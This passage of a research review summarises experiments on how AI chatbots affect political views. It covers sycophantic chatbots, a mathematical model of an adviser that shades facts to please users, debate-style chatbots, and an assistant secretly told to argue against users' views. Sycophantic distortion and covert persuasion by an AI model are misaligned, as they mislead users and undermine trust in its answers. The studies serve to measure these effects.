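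People whose chatbot affirmed their views became more extreme and more certain, while people whose chatbot challenged them became less so. Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests that users are poor at noticing bias in their own favor.

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts for or against the user's view, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on ranked-choice voting, which lets voters list candidates in order of preference. Researchers independently varied whether an AI search tool gave information for or against ranked-choice voting and whether its tone was neutral or flattering. The slant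 of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study outside politics in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to a less agreeable one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more.

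But these results don't show that ordinary assistants make people more extreme. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the less agreeable version may have caused part of the difference. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also reports that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, models without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes.

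Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found that mildly sycophantic advice brought people's decisions closer together. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, including decisions about investing, giving money away and supporting public policies. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after consulting an ordinary chatbot, or after consulting one instructed to be more sycophantic.

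The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 SD. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but it didn't make people more divided than deciding alone did. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

The gap probably narrowed because even slanted advice contained information people lacked. It narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Chatbots may narrow the gap less on abortion or gun control, where users have heard most of the arguments before. Few of the 30 decisions were political, so Conlon and Schwardmann's average is weak evidence about the most divisive issues.

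Findings about what users want also seem to conflict. People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both can be true if people like an assistant that is somewhat on their side but not one that is too sycophantic.

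### A model of an adviser that wants to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when this kind of advice would mislead people. In the model, an AI adviser has more information than the user about a fact that matters to the user. The adviser balances being accurate against making the user feel well off, so it tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

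An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this works. A user hopes that a higher minimum wage will cost no jobs, but the evidence points to a loss of 8 jobs per 1,000. The adviser chooses the answer that makes this total as small as possible:

(answer − 8)² + 4 × (user's final belief − 0)²

The first part penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes leaving the user with an unwelcome belief. Suppose the user is *naive*, meaning that they take the answer at face value, and that they end up halfway between the answer and their earlier belief.

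| Job losses the user expected | Adviser's answer | User's final belief | Final belief after an honest answer of 8 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as they hoped | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 8, worse than they hoped | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The distortion is twice as large for the second user, who hopes for one answer but expects another. The first user already believes the good news, so the adviser gains less by distorting the answer. The second is worried, so the adviser can please them a lot with reassurance. In this example, the adviser talks the second user out of a correct belief.

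In Egorov and Sonin's model, distortion matters most when people's political preferences conflict with their prior beliefs. This is the opposite of the usual fear about echo chambers, which is that people whose beliefs already match their politics are most at risk.

If another naive user hopes to hear that the minimum wage destroys jobs, the adviser will tilt its answer toward that conclusion instead. The two users then disagree more about a factual question only because they wanted different answers. In the full model, this can produce both polarization and more radical views.

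A *sophisticated* user knows about the tilt and corrects for it. Given the first user's hopes and expectations, the adviser always gives half the true figure, so a sophisticated user can double the 4 to get 8. But doubling the answer also doubles its vagueness. If "about 4" could mean 3 to 5, the true figure could be 6 to 10, while an honest "about 8" would have meant 7 to 9. Egorov and Sonin find that sophisticated users can filter out the predictable political tilt but still learn less, because the adviser's messages vary less with the facts.

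They also find that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. Greater sophistication helps users interpret the advice but can also make the advice worse, so it doesn't always help.

Conlon and Schwardmann similarly explain their results by suggesting that most users expect some sycophancy and allow for it, so only an unusual amount misleads them. In their experiment, advice narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have learned what to expect. However, AI use was not randomly assigned, so frequent users may differ in other ways.

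To test the prediction about hopes and beliefs, researchers would need to vary the two separately. Audits of what assistants tell different users, such as the one by Bisbee and colleagues, have mostly used fictional users whose beliefs presumably match their politics. If the model is right, distortion matters least for such users.

### Chatbots that argue back

Chatbots can also reduce polarization when researchers instruct them to disagree. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments in which 1,035 US adults chatted with chatbots. One chatbot argued firmly against the participant's most extreme view on issues such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. Another also argued against that view, but acknowledged the participant's position and asked questions. A third chatted about something unrelated to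 politics.

Both kinds of counterargument made people's views less extreme. The more receptive chatbot also made people feel warmer toward those who disagreed with them.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested how long such a change lasts. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. For half of them, the chatbot tried to move them toward the middle of a seven-point scale, using arguments that Walter had checked for accuracy. This reduced polarization on the issue by about 20 percentage points compared with the other half. A difference remained about a month later in a follow-up survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study. The conversation had little effect on most measures of affective polarization.

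The 20-point figure probably overstates the chatbot's effect, because Walter told the control group's chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. If that worked, part of the gap came from the control group becoming more extreme.

In the second experiment, on immigration, 838 people either talked to a chatbot, talked to a person who could earn $1 for persuading them, or read a list of the same arguments. Polarization fell by about 10 points in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The experiment had no untreated group and excluded people who started at the midpoint, so some of the drop could be ordinary inconsistency between one answer and the next. That problem affects all three groups equally, so it doesn't explain why the chatbot did no better than the list.

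In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The researchers independently varied which party the chatbot claimed to support and whether it agreed with the participant. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that claimed to support their own party and agreed with them.

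Affective polarization was 5.3 points lower among people who met an opponent who agreed with them, mostly because they felt warmer toward the other party. It was 3.1 points lower among those who met an ally who disagreed, but mainly because they felt less warm toward their own party. Participants' own positions on the issue didn't detectably change. The effects on affective polarization were no longer detectable at a follow-up at least four weeks later.

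### What a warning about bias does

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about half of the people with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and their views shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. This is weak evidence that awareness makes no difference, because the groups were small and the people who noticed may have differed from the rest. Labelling a chatbot as biased might therefore still protect people from its influence.

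DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, randomized the warning instead. Their participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was told to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

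Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the other party. A stronger version also described the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photo of him with a politician from that party.

| Message before the conversation | Drop in agreement with the belief (0-to-4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
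| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favors the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's ties and photo | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% interval for the 28% reduction runs from 16% to 40%. The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34% to 22%. People who saw this warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they were resisting its arguments rather than ignoring them.

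Even the stronger warning left almost three-quarters of the effect in place. People who had read it were also less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, which is a drawback because the chatbot was giving accurate information. A warning that a chatbot favors the user's own side might work differently, because people have less reason to argue with one that agrees with them.

### Do people learn from chatbots?

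Many of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants moved toward the experts' view, which is learning in one sense. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, using the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. Neither result is about the kind of political knowledge tested by quizzes on candidates and current events.

*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) tested participants in the US and India on the same knowledge questions before and after they discussed subjects such as crime, air quality and unemployment with a chatbot. The paper concludes that how people engage, and how capable they feel, matter more for learning than the chatbot's explanations. If so, a better explanation won't necessarily produce a better-informed user. But people can also improve on a test by taking it twice, and a before-and-after comparison can't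 rule that out.

In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot that helps voters compare parties generally agreed that it had improved their understanding of politics, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. Daily chatbot users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain than people who rarely or never used chatbots. These gains are self-reported and may partly reflect enthusiasm for the technology. People can also underestimate their learning. Altay and colleagues' participants, who followed news accounts, learned more without feeling better informed.

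None of these experiments compared a chatbot with an ordinary web search, which is what many people would use instead. The history experiment compared AI summaries with Wikipedia, but it measured opinions rather than knowledge. Walter's page of text persuaded people as well as the chatbot did, which is one reason to doubt that conversation conveys information much better than text does.

### How a conversation differs from a feed

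Chatbot experiments usually find larger effects than feed experiments, and an important reason is probably that they concentrate participants' attention on one issue. Nyhan and colleagues changed only a few political posts a day, on whatever topics were in the news. Walter's participants spent several minutes on one issue, with a single speaker and no competing posts.

Larger effects are also easier to detect. An experiment needs only about 120 people per group to detect a shift of 0.36 SD, so a chatbot experiment with a few hundred people can be informative when a feed experiment of the same size would not be.

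Unlike a post, a chatbot can also answer objections. Participants in Walter's study felt that the chatbot addressed their concerns better than a person or a text did, and they enjoyed it more. But it didn't persuade them more, so this advantage may matter less for a single argument than it seems. It could matter more over time if it keeps people talking to the chatbot.

Users shape their conversations with a chatbot, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change in their views or knowledge. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot, who will provoke different replies from it. Random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of being assigned to that chatbot, but not the effect of the particular arguments a user reads.

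That also gives users some control over the slant. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. When people wrote their own questions, they showed little sign of seeking agreement and no sign of avoiding disagreement. But they rated answers that contradicted their views as the least credible, and then looked for information closer to their views. When they could choose arguments from previews, they picked more from their own side. A conversation that starts out even-handed may therefore become one-sided as the user reacts to the answers.

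Differences in timing exaggerate the contrast between chatbots and feeds. Most chatbot experiments measure attitudes within minutes, whereas the experiments that altered feeds in 2020 measured them after weeks or months. Follow-up results so far are mixed. Walter still found less extreme views on Ukraine after a month, but the warmer feelings that Kim and colleagues found had faded. Changes in policy views may last longer than changes in feelings about a party, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to establish this.

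### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant to study what happens when people use a chatbot for whatever they like. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight more weeks. Participants in all groups earned money for having at least ten conversations a week.

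One group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
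|---|---|---|
| Shift in views (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The hidden arguments had so little effect partly because few people saw them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income.

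Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the assistant's argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives about 0.07 SD for the people the argument reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats gave the assistant more openings to raise its arguments heard more of them but didn't change their views more. A passing remark is probably less convincing than a whole conversation on the subject.

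Timing may also explain part of the difference, since Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect of the hidden instructions was 0.10 SD. Their own behavior put them in this group, so the figure is only suggestive.

A side experiment gives a better idea of how much of the effect would last. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It argued in favor of social media to some and gave others a balanced view. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. A conversation on an assigned subject can therefore have a lasting effect, though most of the 0.36 SD from the open conversation might not persist.

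People also noticed the hidden persuasion to some extent. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they didn't use it significantly less during the experiment.

Political conversations are uncommon outside experiments too. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 3% to 4% of conversations in two large collections of chatbot logs were political, and that most of these involved practical tasks rather than expressions of opinion. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 6% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues and 0.5% concerned elections or voting. Even these small shares could amount to many conversations, given how many people use these systems.

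The eight-week experiment is a good test of what happens when a company secretly tries to change people's minds, but a poorer test of an assistant whose slant the user requests. The hidden assistant had to wait for a chance to bring up politics, and it always argued against the user's view. When someone asks for a political answer, the assistant doesn't have to wait, and the user may well be asking for arguments they already like.
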